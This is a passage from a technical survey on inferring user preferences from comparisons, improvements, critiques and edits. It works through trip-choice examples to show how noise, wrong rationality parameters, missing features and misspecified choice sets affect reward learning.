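| Noise added to utility | The value of each option | Yes | Yes, if the errors persist between questions |
| Equal and Skip teachers | Which questions get a clear answer | Equal declares them ties; Skip ignores closeness | Yes, in what they leave out |
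| Myopic teacher | Which parts of a clip count | Often, but large gaps can go wrong too | Yes |
| Language model | Unknown | Not necessarily | Yes |

### When do errors average out?

In the perceptron's regret bound, the user's mistakes appear only as the average slack divided by $\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha = 1/2$ and the slack alternates between 0.5 and −0.5. The total slack never exceeds 0.5, so the slack term is at most $1/T$, or 0.01 after 100 rounds. If the slack is instead 0.1 in every round, the term stays at 0.2 no matter how many rounds there are.

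A systematic error can cause lasting regret. If the traveller always judges museums by a weight of 4 when a museum is really worth 2 to her, P looks better to her than Q. The system settles on P, and she returns it unchanged. The regret and the slack term in the bound are then both 1 in every round.

Random errors can also leave lasting regret, because errors that average zero in the user's judgement may not average zero in the slack once the system shows the best option. For example, suppose the user makes normal errors with standard deviation 1 in the utility of each trip, drawn anew every round. If S is left out, she replaces P with Q 76% of the time when the system shows P, and replaces Q with P 24% of the time when it shows Q.

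When she returns Q unchanged, the feature difference is zero, so the perceptron's weights don't change. The next slip therefore moves the system back to P whether she has correctly confirmed Q once or twenty times. In the long run, the system shows P in 24% of rounds, and its average regret stays at 0.24.

In Shivaswamy and Joachims's bounds for both general and strongly convex losses, good answers no longer cancel bad ones. For example, slacks of 0.5 and −0.5 average 0.25 instead of 0, so the bound no longer goes to zero.

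In *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation*, Raman, Joachims and colleagues (2013) found that this kind of instability matters in practice. Existing coactive algorithms can be unstable and ineffective when feedback is substantially noisy and biased. Clicks on search results are both, since people tend to click on whatever is near the top. To fix this, they show the user a slightly perturbed version of the ranking the system considers best. They prove bounds on the new algorithm's average regret, and report that it performed substantially better than existing methods on benchmarks and in a study with users of a live search engine.

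The trip example shows why this might work. If the system shows P and Q equally often, whatever its current weights, it receives a correction towards Q in 38% of rounds and one towards P in 12%. The weight difference in favour of Q now grows steadily, and an occasional mistake by the user can't reverse it. In a ranking, swapping neighbouring results also gives each a turn in the higher position, so the user's habit of clicking higher results favours neither.

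The drawback of the perturbation is that the system shows P half the time while it swaps the two trips, which is more often than it did without any remedy. The swaps are worthwhile if they do little harm, as with neighbouring search results, or if the system stops swapping once its weights have settled. The traveller who consistently overrates museums would not benefit, since her answers would push the weights towards P however often the system swapped the trips.

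Larger steps can also make random errors worse. In one of Goetschalckx and colleagues' tests on noisy data, even their rule that weights updates by effort did worse than the ordinary perceptron. It did almost as well when they limited the expert to a random number of changes per proposal, between 5 and 15.

*Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2025) also uses deliberate perturbation. Its algorithm moves the current option slightly in a random direction, asks which of the two is better, and uses the noisy answers to estimate which way to move. A vote for the current option also provides information, unlike an unchanged answer in the perceptron. The convergence result assumes a smooth loss and bounded variance, but bounded variance doesn't rule out a user with a consistent bias, whose answers may vary very little.

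### Assuming the wrong rationality parameter

Unlike the perceptron, methods that fit the Bradley-Terry model use a model of how often people err. They can go wrong by assuming the wrong kind of error as well as the wrong amount.

Suppose the traveller flips 10% of her answers, however much the two trips differ in value, and a learner fits the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 1$ to many comparisons of each pair of trips. The better trip wins 90% of the time in every pair, so the data don't show that the step from S to P is worth twice as much as the step from P to Q. The best fit makes both steps worth about 1.63, which gives weights of 1.63 for "museum" and 3.27 for "indoor-in-winter" instead of the true 2 and 3. The learner still ranks the three trips correctly. But if the catalogue later added a trip with two museums, each worth 2 to her, the learner would rate it equal to Q, although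 it is worth 4 and Q is worth 3.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) ran the main study of a wrong $\beta$, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They simulated people who taught a robot to move around a grid of coloured cells, where the reward depended on the colours. The robot received comparisons, demonstrations or commands to stop. In one condition it assumed $\beta = 1$. In another it first estimated $\beta$ in a practice phase, where the person pursued four known goals and answered five questions about each. The robot then had to infer an unknown goal from five answers.

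When the simulated people made many mistakes, using the estimated $\beta$ led to much lower regret than using the default, and worked about as well as using the true value. Assuming too high a $\beta$ was worse than assuming too low a one, so Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side if a good estimate isn't available.

This happens because a learner that assumes a high $\beta$ treats mistakes as strong evidence. Suppose the true $\beta$ is 1 and the system is choosing between two hypotheses about the traveller, the true weights (2, 3) and the reversed weights (3, 2). It asks her to compare P and Q five times. About 12% of the time, she will by chance pick P more often than Q. The table shows the probability the system assigns to the wrong weights after three votes for P and two for Q, if it initially considered both hypotheses equally likely.

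| Assumed β | Belief in the wrong weights |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

At 73%, the system has reason to ask again or to look for a trip that is good under both hypotheses, but at 99.995% it does not. As the assumed $\beta$ goes to infinity, a single mistake by the user permanently rules out the true weights.

Ghosal and colleagues support the asymmetry with three propositions. Two of them match this example. A higher assumed $\beta$ concentrates belief on fewer reward functions, and after a mistake, the probability of the answer under the true reward falls exponentially with $\beta$. They also claim that if the person never errs, the true reward is a best fit to the data whatever $\beta$ the robot assumes. But their proof treats the probability of an answer as depending only on the value of the chosen option, when it also depends on the values of the rejected ones.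 If an errorless traveller picks Q over P and the learner assumes $\beta = 1$, her true weights give this answer a probability of 73%, but weights of (1, 5) give it 98%. For a single comparison, though, any weights that rank the two trips the wrong way give her answer a probability below 50%, so they always fit worse than the true ones.

With a low assumed $\beta$, the system needs more answers to become confident. These tests don't measure that drawback, because the robot always received the same number of answers. If the system keeps asking until it is 95% sure of one of the two hypotheses, that hypothesis needs a lead of 3 answers with $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$ it needs a lead of 30, which is impossible if the user answers only a dozen questions.

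A wrong $\beta$ can also lead the system to ask the wrong type of question. In one simulation, people were very reliable in comparisons ($\beta = 10$) and very unreliable in demonstrations ($\beta = 0.1$). A robot that assumed $\beta = 1$ for both overrated demonstrations and underrated comparisons. Its results improved considerably when it used the correct $\beta$ values to choose the type of question.

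A user study supported the same conclusion. Seven people gave comparisons and demonstrations for five goals, using controls that made demonstrations difficult. Estimating $\beta$ helped with the demonstrations but made little difference to the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Estimating $\beta$ helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. The study shows that the effect can occur with real people, but it had too few participants to give a reliable estimate of the effect's usual size.

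### When the errors are not random at all

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with consistent biases, while the robot still modeled their choices as beta-noisy. Myopic people undervalued later rewards, extremal people cared mostly about the most intense moment, and optimistic people overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Estimating $\beta$ reduced regret for the myopic and extremal people but not for the optimistic ones. Even for those two groups, regret often stayed well above that of a robot given the exact bias.

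Lowering $\beta$ makes the robot rely less on people's behaviour but doesn't account for the direction of their errors. The best-fitting $\beta$ was similar across goals for myopia, so an estimate from the practice phase also worked for the real task, but it varied across goals for optimism. Under extreme myopia or optimism, every candidate reward function explained the behaviour about equally well, and collecting more of the same behaviour would not have helped.

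In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how accurate a model of the user has to be. They constructed small biases in behaviour that led to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they also identified conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so that a better model of people guarantees a better result.

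In the Bradley-Terry model, a small change in choice probability can have a large or small effect on the inferred utility difference. If a user picks A over B 99.9% of the time, the inferred difference at $\beta = 1$ is 6.9, and if she picks it 99.99% of the time, it is 9.2. This barely noticeable change in behaviour moves the estimate by 2.3, while a change of the same size near 50% moves it by less than 0.004. If every choice probability lies between 5% and 95%, a one-percentage-point error in the model can shift the estimate by at most about 0.2. Questions with uncertain answers therefore give a more robust estimate of *how much* better an option is.

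### Can behaviour alone separate values from mistakes?

All these methods assume that the user is at least trying to get what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, argue that behaviour can't establish this. They describe a person's behaviour $\pi$ as the product of a reward function $R$, which stands for her values, and a planner $p$, which turns values into actions, mistakes included:

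$$\pi = p(R)$$

An observer sees only the behaviour $\pi$, and for any reward function, some planner would produce it. Suppose the traveller answers comparisons among the three trips with the frequencies that the Bradley-Terry model gives at $\beta = 1$. The explanations in this table all predict the same answer frequencies for every question.

| Weights for "museum" and "indoor-in-winter" | How she chooses | Trip the system should show |
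|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | Favours what she values (β = 1) | Q |
| −2 and −3 | Favours what she dislikes (β = −1) | S |
| 0 and 0 | Follows fixed habits and values nothing | Any |

Another explanation makes her perfectly rational, with a reward for choosing exactly as she does. No further comparison can eliminate any of the four.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. Reversing both the values and the planner adds only a few symbols to a computer program. The explanations based on habit or perfect rationality require little more than a description of the behaviour, so they are almost as short as any explanation can be. The true account of a person has to include which of her choices are mistakes, and because that information isn't in the behaviour, the true account is probably longer than the absurd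 ones.

They conclude that learning values requires assumptions about how values relate to behaviour, and that observation can't supply those assumptions. They don't conclude that learning values is impossible. One reply is that such assumptions are easy to make, since everyone already assumes that people tend to favour what they value. That assumption rules out the negative $\beta$ and the traveller who values nothing.

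This settles the absurd cases but not the ordinary ones. The traveller in the earlier example, who judges museums by a weight of 4, may really value them that much, or she may value them at 2 and keep forgetting how crowded they are. She favours what seems best to her in both cases, but the learner should recommend P in the first and Q in the second.

Another reply is to observe people when the values are known. The practice phase of Ghosal and colleagues does this by giving people a goal and measuring how well they pursue it. With $R$ fixed, behaviour does reveal something about $p$. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, went further and trained a neural network to imitate the planner, including its biases. Learning the planner could lead to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias, but the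 approximations it required worsened the inferences by more than learning the planner improved them.

Both approaches assume that people make the same mistakes with an assigned goal as with their own. A participant who carefully steers a robot towards the blue cells may still forget about crowds when she plans her own holiday. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that getting people to adopt an assigned goal at all may be difficult in some settings.

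The strict form of the argument still applies when the learner asks for reasons, because a critique is also behaviour, and a strange enough planner could produce any critique. But if we assume that people's stated reasons usually reflect their values, a critique can distinguish cases that choices alone can't. For example, a traveller who says she chose P because it would be quiet has revealed a mistake.

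### Why a missing feature looks like a careless user

Suppose the user's true utility includes a part $m(x)$ that comes from features the system lacks, and write $\hat{\phi}$ and $\hat{w}$ for the features it has and their true weights. In a comparison,

$$u^*(A) - u^*(B) = \hat{w}\cdot\bigl(\hat{\phi}(A) - \hat{\phi}(B)\bigr) + \bigl(m(A) - m(B)\bigr)$$

The last term occupies the same place in the formula as the random error in the model with noisy utilities. In both cases, something the system doesn't observe makes one option look better or worse than expected. In a large catalogue where each pair of options comes up only once, the term varies from question to question much as random noise would.

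If the traveller who never errs picks P over S ten times and Q over P ten times, the system that knows only "museum" fits her answers best with a museum weight of zero, which makes both options equally likely in every comparison. A system that estimates $\beta$, like the robot that Bobu and colleagues studied, would model her as answering at random.

Repeating a question helps to distinguish random noise from a missing feature. Someone who answers at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking Q over P ten times out of ten, so a unanimous result suggests a missing feature. This works only if the noise is independent each time. A user with a consistent bias would also give the same answer every time, and her choices alone wouldn't show whether the cause was a bias or a missing feature. For example, the Myopic teacher behaves exactly like someone who values reward near the end of a clip for its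 own sake.

The system should average over random slips, add any missing feature to its list, and correct for a bias instead of learning it. Treating a missing feature as noise does limited harm if the feature is unrelated to the ones the system has, because its effects then tend to cancel out. If the missing feature is correlated with a known one, its effects push the estimate in one direction. For example, if the system only compares P with Q, the trip without a museum wins every time, so the system infers that the traveller dislikes museums and becomes more confident with each answer.

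## What does an improvement or a critique reveal that a pairwise comparison does not?

An answer to a pairwise comparison carries at most one bit of information, and it carries the full bit only if the system assigned both answers equal probability and the user never errs. Suppose the system is again deciding between the traveller's true weights, (2, 3), and the reversed weights, (3, 2), and asks her to compare P with Q. If she never errs, her answer identifies her weights. At $\beta = 1$ she picks the trip she values less 27% of the time, and her answer carries only about 0.16 bits.

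A request for an improvement has many more possible answers than a pairwise comparison. On the grid where Teso and colleagues tested Coactive Critiquing, the user can return any of 9,999 other points or leave the proposal unchanged, so an answer can give at most $\log_2 10{,}000$, or about 13.3, bits of information. That maximum requires all 10,000 answers to be equally likely, but their simulated user makes the smallest change that looks better, so her answers cluster around the proposal. If she always returned one of the 24 points less than three steps away, the maximum would be about 4.6 bits.

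The preference perceptron uses far less than this, because its update depends only on the option shown and the option returned. From these it learns a single inequality, $w\cdot(\phi(\bar{x})-\phi(x)) > 0$. If the user returns the nearest better option, her answer also implies that every nearer option is no better:

$$w\cdot\bigl(\phi(x')-\phi(x)\bigr) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ nearer to } x \text{ than } \bar{x}$$

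An improvement exactly three steps away on the grid therefore implies 25 inequalities, one for the returned point and 24 for the points the user passed over. Some of these inequalities are trivial, since neighbouring points often lie inside the same rectangles.

The trips show how much this can matter. Suppose the system knows both features and treats each weight as equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the other. It shows S to a traveller who never errs and considers P before Q because P is the smaller change.

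| Answer | Probability | What it implies | What the single inequality keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1/2 | Museum weight positive (1 bit) | The same (1 bit) |
| Q | 1/4 | Museum weight negative, indoor-in-winter weight positive (2 bits) | Indoor-in-winter weight positive (1 bit) |
| S, unchanged | 1/4 | Both weights negative (2 bits) | Nothing |

The user's answer gives 1.5 bits on average. A learner that ignores the options the user passed over keeps only the single inequality, which gives 0.75 bits on average. That is less than the one bit it would have got from a simple comparison of S with P.

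The extra inequalities hold only if the traveller searches in this order. If she values museums at 2 but sees Q first and returns it, a learner that assumes the smallest change infers that she dislikes museums. The perceptron's inequality still holds, because Q is better than S however she found it.

### Which options did she turn down?

Jeon and colleagues describe this problem in general terms with a framework called reward-rational choice, which treats every answer as a noisy choice from a set of possible answers. The learner needs the choice set and a "grounding function" that maps each possible answer to something with a utility. It can then use the formula for beta-noisy choice to update its beliefs about the weights.

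In a comparison, the choice set is the two options on the screen, and the grounding function maps each option to itself. When a person corrects a robot by pushing its arm, the set contains every push she could have made. The grounding function turns each push into a complete path by smoothly bending the robot's planned path through the new position while keeping its ends fixed.

The same preference can reveal different things depending on which options the person chose from. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, her choice can show that she wants the robot to avoid the rug, but not that she wants it to reach the goal. If she demonstrates a path herself, the robot treats it as better than every other path, including those that never reach the goal, so it also learns that the goal matters.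 The robot doesn't learn this from a correction, because all the corrected paths end at the goal.

For an improvement, Jeon and colleagues use the smallest possible set, containing only the option shown and the option returned, so the answer is equivalent to a comparison. Suppose the system shows S and again considers the weights (2, 3) and (3, 2) equally likely. The table gives the probability it assigns to the true weights, (2, 3), after one answer at $\beta = 1$.

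| Trip returned | If she chose between S and that trip | If she chose among all three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 52% | 73% |
| P | 48% | 27% |

If the traveller considered all three trips, the learner can infer more from her answer by using the larger set. But if she saw only S and P and returned P, the correct belief is 48%. A learner that assumes she considered the whole catalogue ends up at 27%, because it treats Q, which she never saw, as an option she rejected.

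*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this kind of error. In its example, a shopper notices only an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes she also saw a cheaper packet with more peanuts infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

Experiments with simulated demonstrations in small grid worlds containing lava tested several kinds of mismatch between the options a person chose from and the options the robot assumed she had. The median regret was zero for every kind, so the error often did no harm. The worst cases arose when the two sets only partly overlapped and the person's set lacked the best option. Regret could then be ten times the maximum for the milder mismatches. At the extreme, the person's answer is the worst option in the robot's assumed set under her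 true preferences, and the robot learns the opposite of what she wants.

In a further test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal. The robot assumed that she had also considered a path that avoided the lava without reaching the goal, and it learned a badly wrong reward from her choice. Freedman and colleagues did not test improvements, but the same error could easily occur with them, since Shivaswamy and Joachims expect users to search only part of the catalogue.

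A recent review of image segmentation, the task of dividing an image into regions such as object and background, separates the two sources of information in a correction. Sporring (2026), in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, splits what a correction reveals about the desired result into what the marked location reveals and what the label adds:

$$I(\text{target};\ \text{correction}) = I(\text{target};\ \text{location}) + I(\text{target};\ \text{label} \mid \text{location})$$

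Here $I$ is the average information in bits. In Sporring's example, two possible targets label both pixels on the screen as background and differ only in another image. The teacher follows a rule the learner knows, marking the first pixel if the first target is correct and the second pixel if the second target is. The label is "background" in both cases, so the location supplies the whole bit. A learner that doesn't know the rule gains no information from the label or the location.

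An improvement also has two parts. The first, that Q is better than S, corresponds to the label. The second, that she returned Q instead of P, corresponds to the location. Only the second requires an assumption about how she searches.

Sporring also warns against assuming that whatever a person leaves alone is correct. If she marks 10% of the places she is shown, it may be that 10% are wrong and she catches every error, or that 20% are wrong and she misses half. We can't tell which from her corrections alone. Likewise, a traveller who changes the museum but not the hotel may like the hotel or may not have looked at it.

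### When do edits behave like comparisons?

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) derives Bradley-Terry preferences from an assumption about how often people change one text into another, so it doesn't have to specify a choice set.

A language model writes a draft $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$, and the user turns it into $y'$ with probability $q(y' \mid y)$. Let $c(y)$ be the average amount of editing that draft $y$ receives. The goal is a model that favours drafts needing little editing but stays close to the original model:

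$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{-c(y)/\tau}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a larger $\tau$ keeps the model closer to the original. Misra and colleagues call this parameter $\beta$, but it works like the inverse of the rationality parameter. Their "balance equation" is

$$\frac{q(y' \mid y)}{q(y \mid y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi^*(y)}$$

If the target model is three times as likely to write $y'$ as $y$, the user must be three times as likely to change $y$ into $y'$ as to change $y'$ into $y$.

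Now take a pair of different texts that appears in the data. Either the model wrote $y$ and the user changed it into $y'$, or the reverse. If we count the edited version as the preferred one, the probability that $y'$ wins is

$$P(y' \text{ beats } y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,q(y' \mid y)}{\pi_0(y)\,q(y' \mid y) + \pi_0(y')\,q(y \mid y')}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $\pi_0(y)\,q(y' \mid y)$ leaves 1 on top and 1 plus a ratio below. The balance equation lets us rewrite that ratio:

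$$\frac{\pi_0(y')}{\pi_0(y)}\cdot\frac{q(y \mid y')}{q(y' \mid y)} = \frac{\pi_0(y')}{\pi_0(y)}\cdot\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{-c(y)/\tau}}{\pi_0(y')\,e^{-c(y')/\tau}} = e^{-(c(y)-c(y'))/\tau}$$

The original model's probabilities cancel, which gives

$$P(y' \text{ beats } y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(c(y)-c(y'))/\tau}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with $-c$ as the utility and $1/\tau$ as the rationality parameter. Misra and colleagues state the result without dividing by $\tau$, which is correct only when $\tau = 1$. The result justifies training on edits with standard methods for pairwise preferences, even though the user wrote one of the two texts.

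The "utility" in this result measures how little editing a draft needs, which may differ from how much the user values it. An invitation with the wrong date needs one word changed, while one with a slightly stiff tone may need a complete rewrite. The first would then have the higher utility, although sending it would be much worse.

The balance equation also fails for a user who makes minimal edits. If she never makes mistakes, she sometimes changes S into P but never P into S. The equation then holds only if the target model gives S a probability of zero, but the formula for $\pi^*$ gives every option the system can propose a positive probability.

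Allowing for mistakes doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the traveller goes through the other trips, starting with the one most similar to the proposed trip, and returns the first that looks better. P and S are the most alike, and P and Q the least. Each of her judgements follows the Bradley-Terry model at $\beta = 1$, and the system proposes all three trips equally often. The difference in utility that her edits imply between two trips is the logarithm of the ratio between the rates at which she changes each into the other.

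| Pair | Edits towards the better trip | Edits towards the worse trip | Implied difference | True difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S and P | 88% of the times she sees S | 12% of the times she sees P | 2.00 | 2 |
| P and Q | 64% of the times she sees P | 26% of the times she sees Q | 0.92 | 1 |
| S and Q | 11% of the times she sees S | 5% of the times she sees Q | 0.87 | 3 |

If a Bradley-Terry model fitted these edits, the first two differences would add up to the third. The first two add up to 2.92, but the edits between S and Q imply a difference of 0.87. When she sees S, she usually stops at P without considering Q, so she rarely changes S to Q, however much she would prefer it. The edits between each pair still favour the better trip, so a learner would misjudge how much better Q is before it got the order wrong.

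The balance breaks because the user stops at the nearest improvement, not because her search is limited. If one other trip came to mind at random and she chose between it and the proposal, S would bring Q to mind as readily as Q would bring S, and her edits would follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with her own utilities. Misra and colleagues give an example of a user who satisfies their equation, but she is very far from editing minimally, because the text she returns doesn't depend on the draft at all.

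### What does a critique add?

A comparison can only constrain the weights of features the system already has. If the system's only feature is "museum", the traveller's preference for Q over S can reveal an error, but more comparisons judged by that feature won't identify what is missing. Geometrically, the comparisons narrow down a point on a line, but the true weights lie in a plane, and a critique adds the missing dimension.

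Naming the feature can provide a lot of information. In the earlier example with 760 possible combinations of two attribute values, naming one combination provides up to $\log_2 760$, or about 9.6 bits. A system that considered all 760 equally likely would need at least ten error-free comparisons to identify the right one.

A critique can also provide information about the weights. Suppose the traveller replaces S with a winter trip that has both a museum and indoor activities, and names "indoor-in-winter" as the feature with the largest contribution. If her answer is accurate, that weight is positive and at least as large as the museum weight. The system would learn the same thing if she preferred Q to P. Coactive Critiquing doesn't use this information. An imperfect user's critique would be weaker evidence. The simulated user of Teso and colleagues names "indoor-in-winter" 60% of the time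 if her weights are (2, 3) and 40% if they are (3, 2), so one critique would raise the system's belief in the true weights from 50% to 60%.

### Could a flexible model learn the feature from comparisons?

One could object that the difficulty comes from the short list of features. A neural network given the full description of each trip can form its own features, so with enough comparisons it could learn that being indoors matters in winter.

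This argument is right in principle, and it applies to most of what the system can learn from critiques in Coactive Critiquing. Each critique has to become a feature the system can compute, so the option's description must already contain the necessary facts. A sufficiently flexible model could therefore represent the same function without that feature. A critique would extend what the system can learn in principle only if it led the designer to collect new data, such as how noisy each hotel is.

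The remaining difference is the number of answers required. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that comparisons convey relatively little information per label, which makes reward models prone to "causal confusion", where the model gives credit to the wrong property. For example, if all the winter trips in the comparisons are indoors, "winter" explains the answers as well as "indoor-in-winter" does. The mistake would appear only when the catalogue gained a winter walking tour. Comparisons that included such a tour would correct it, but someone would have to think to include one, whereas a critique could name the right feature immediately.

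A company that collects comparisons from thousands of people can ask this many questions, and features learned from the answers may also work for new users. This argument is weaker for one traveller with an unusual preference, because other people's answers won't reveal it and she is unlikely to answer hundreds of questions about a single holiday.

### What comparisons do better

Comparing two options can be easier than improving one, because the user doesn't have to search for anything. She can compare two tours through a set of cities by adding up their distances, but finding a shorter tour may take a long search. Producing an answer isn't always harder than judging one, though. Deleting an unwanted museum from a ten-day itinerary takes a moment, while comparing two such itineraries means reading both. Metz and colleagues say that comparisons are popular because people are assumed to find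 them easier than giving absolute scores. That doesn't establish whether comparisons are also easier than improvements.

A comparison also lets the system decide what to ask about. In reward-rational choice, it can calculate the expected information gain of each possible question and ask the one with the highest. This is especially useful when the user is noisy and the catalogue is large. Suppose the earlier catalogue contains P, Q and 100 trips as poor as S. At $\beta = 1$, a traveller choosing freely usually picks one of the poor trips, and the system learns nothing from that about whether her weights are (2, 3) or (3, 2). Her choice gives about 0.03 bits on average. If the system asks her to compare P with Q, her answer gives 0.16 bits, almost five times as much, even though there are only two possible answers.

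Comparisons can sometimes reveal more. Ghosal and colleagues built a simple environment in which a few parameters determine whether a comparison or a free choice among all the options is more informative. Jeon and colleagues found that the most informative type of feedback can also change during learning. In simulations with error-free answers, demonstrations narrowed down the reward quickly at first and then added little, while comparisons took longer but eventually narrowed it down further.

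Finally, a comparison can involve options far from the current proposal. In coactive learning, one side of every pair is the option that the system currently ranks highest, so the perceptron in the trip example could settle on Q without learning that the traveller likes museums. A single comparison of S with P would reveal that preference.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) makes a related argument about robots. A corrected path must begin in the same state as the robot's own path, whereas a comparison can involve any two paths, so the set of all possible comparisons leaves less uncertainty about the reward than the set of all possible corrections. This advantage depends on the restriction to a common starting state, and the result does not show how much a single answer reveals. In the trip catalogue, improvements could in principle supply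 the same three rankings as comparisons if the system showed the right trips.

When the system chooses a pair to compare, it can only choose one that helps distinguish between the hypotheses it already has. If none of them includes "indoor-in-winter", the system predicts that the traveller will be indifferent between two trips that differ only in that feature, so it has no reason to ask about them. In an improvement, the traveller chooses the second trip herself, so the two trips can differ in a feature the system had no reason to test.

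## Which kind of feedback has taught more in experiments?

Experiments that compare kinds of feedback usually give the learner the same number of answers of each kind. But one kind of answer can take the user much more work than another, and in a simulation, the experimenter can give the learner much more help through one kind than another. The 2017 tests of Coactive Critiquing don't settle how it compares with pairwise comparisons, because every other method tested also learned from improvements.

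### Asking for a reason after a comparison

The closest test of a critique-like question is a robotics experiment in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018), which taught a simulated car a user's preferred driving style. The car's reward was a weighted sum of seven features, including its speed and its distance from other cars. In one condition, the user chose the better of two short drives. In the other, she also named the feature most responsible for her preference.

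The system treats the reason as another noisy choice:

$$P(\text{name } i) = \frac{e^{\beta_f\, w_i\,|\Delta\phi_i|}}{\sum_j e^{\beta_f\, w_j\,|\Delta\phi_j|}}$$

Here $\Delta\phi_i$ is the difference between the two options in feature $i$, and $\beta_f$ sets how reliably she names the feature that matters most. Suppose the traveller compares P with Q, and $\beta_f = 1$. Both features differ by 1, so she names "indoor-in-winter" 73% of the time and "museum" 27%. Because of the absolute value, she may name the museum even when she has just chosen Q, which has none. The formula also goes wrong for features she dislikes, since their weights are negative and she becomes less likely to name a feature the more she dislikes it. When Basu and colleagues fitted $\beta_f$ to real answers, they took the absolute value of the whole product, which avoids the problem with negative weights.

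If the system is deciding between the weights (2, 3) and (3, 2), her choice of Q at $\beta = 1$ raises its belief in the true weights from 50% to 73%, and the reason "indoor-in-winter" then raises it to 88%. Repeating the comparison instead and getting the same answer would also have raised it to 88%. With only two features, a reason is therefore no more informative than another comparison, but it can be more informative when the user picks one feature out of seven.

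Unlike in Coactive Critiquing, the system here has all seven features from the start and uses the reasons only to improve its estimate of the weights. The experiment therefore doesn't test how well people reveal features that a designer has left out.

Basu and colleagues simulated users with 20 different sets of true weights, who answered up to 40 queries. When the users made no errors, queries with reasons did significantly better on all four measures: the probability the system gave to the true weights, the total probability of similar weights, the alignment between the true and estimated weights, and regret in test environments. The statistical effect was by far the largest for the probability of the true weights and the smallest for alignment, so the reasons may have increased the system's confidence more than they improved its best guess.

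The researchers first ran a pilot study with a few real people to estimate how noisy their answers were, so that the simulated users would make realistic errors. The rationality parameter for comparisons averaged 1.6 when people only compared drives and 5.65 when they also gave reasons. If two drives' rewards differ by 0.5, a user with these values would choose the worse drive 31% of the time when only comparing and 6% of the time when also giving reasons.

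This surprised Basu and colleagues. They suggest that the comparisons were easier because the system that asked for reasons selected drives that differed in only a few features. The Bradley-Terry model does not account for this effect, but the simulated user of Teso and colleagues shows it. The participants also believed that the feature questions had improved their comparisons, rating this 6.0 out of 7 on average.

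With noisy simulated users, queries with reasons again did better on all four measures, but some of that advantage could come from less noisy comparisons. The paper is also inconsistent about the noise it simulated. Under the definitions in the text, one caption sets the rationality parameter to 5 for comparisons without reasons and 2 for comparisons with reasons, the reverse of the pilot result.

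Another simulation isolates the effect of the reasons better, because the comparisons were free of errors and only the noise in the reasons varied. When the simulated users named features at random, the system learned about as well as from comparisons alone. As the noise fell, it improved towards the level reached with perfect reasons. The result was not very sensitive to the system's assumption about the noise, which was $\beta_f = 2.5$ although the pilot estimate was 3.8.

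Letting users decline to give a reason also helped. For one set of true weights, the system ended with about 80% of its belief on similar weights when users could say "I don't know", and 60% when they had to answer. Basu and colleagues then gave the system a more accurate model of the user, which included when to expect an "I don't know", so that it could avoid such questions. The figure fell to 23%. They attribute this to a poor interaction with the rule for choosing queries, which considers only how informative a question is.

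Finally, ten students each answered 20 queries of each type. The system learned two reward functions per person, and each participant compared the drives they produced in ten test environments. Participants chose the drive from the reward function learned with reasons 74% of the time. They also rated it higher on how well it matched what they wanted and how much they would like to ride in the car. On average, they rated the usefulness of the feature questions 5.8 out of 7.

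This is better evidence than the simulations because real people judged the outcome. The study shows that adding reasons to a fixed number of comparisons helps, but 20 comparisons with reasons require 40 answers, and 40 plain comparisons might have taught the system as much. The participants were ten students, all with driving experience and comfortable with the questions, so the study doesn't show how the general public would do.

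### When silence counts as an answer

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask the user which option she prefers, which option is better on individual features, and which features mattered. The system assumes that any feature she doesn't mention was irrelevant to that decision. It can then create new training pairs by swapping the two options' values on any combination of unmentioned features and keeping the same answer, without asking the user anything more. With five unmentioned features, one comparison yields up to 31 extra pairs.

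The assumption is risky if the user names only her main reason, as in a critique query. Suppose a traveller prefers a winter trip with indoor activities, a museum and a sea view to a trip with none of these. The indoor activities are worth 3 to her and the other two features 2 each, but she mentions only the activities. Swapping the other two features between the trips leaves the first worth 3 and makes the second worth 4, but the system still wrongly labels the first as preferred. The method is safer when users list everything that mattered, which is closer to what Peng and colleagues ask them to do.

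In tests on choosing mushrooms from images and booking flights from text descriptions, the full method needed fewer comparisons to learn an accurate reward than one that learned only from choices between options. It also outperformed a version that used only the swapped pairs. In a user study, the richer questions did not significantly increase people's effort. As in the driving study, the reward was a sum over features the system already had.

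Reasons that people volunteer are harder to use. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback in two large sets of conversations between people and chatbots. They tested whether a language model improves more when it is trained on what users objected to, such as a need for clarification, as well as on whether they were satisfied. Adding the objections helped on a benchmark of short questions written by people but not on one with longer, more complex questions. A passing remark in a conversation may explain much less than an answer to a direct question about two options that differ in a few known features.

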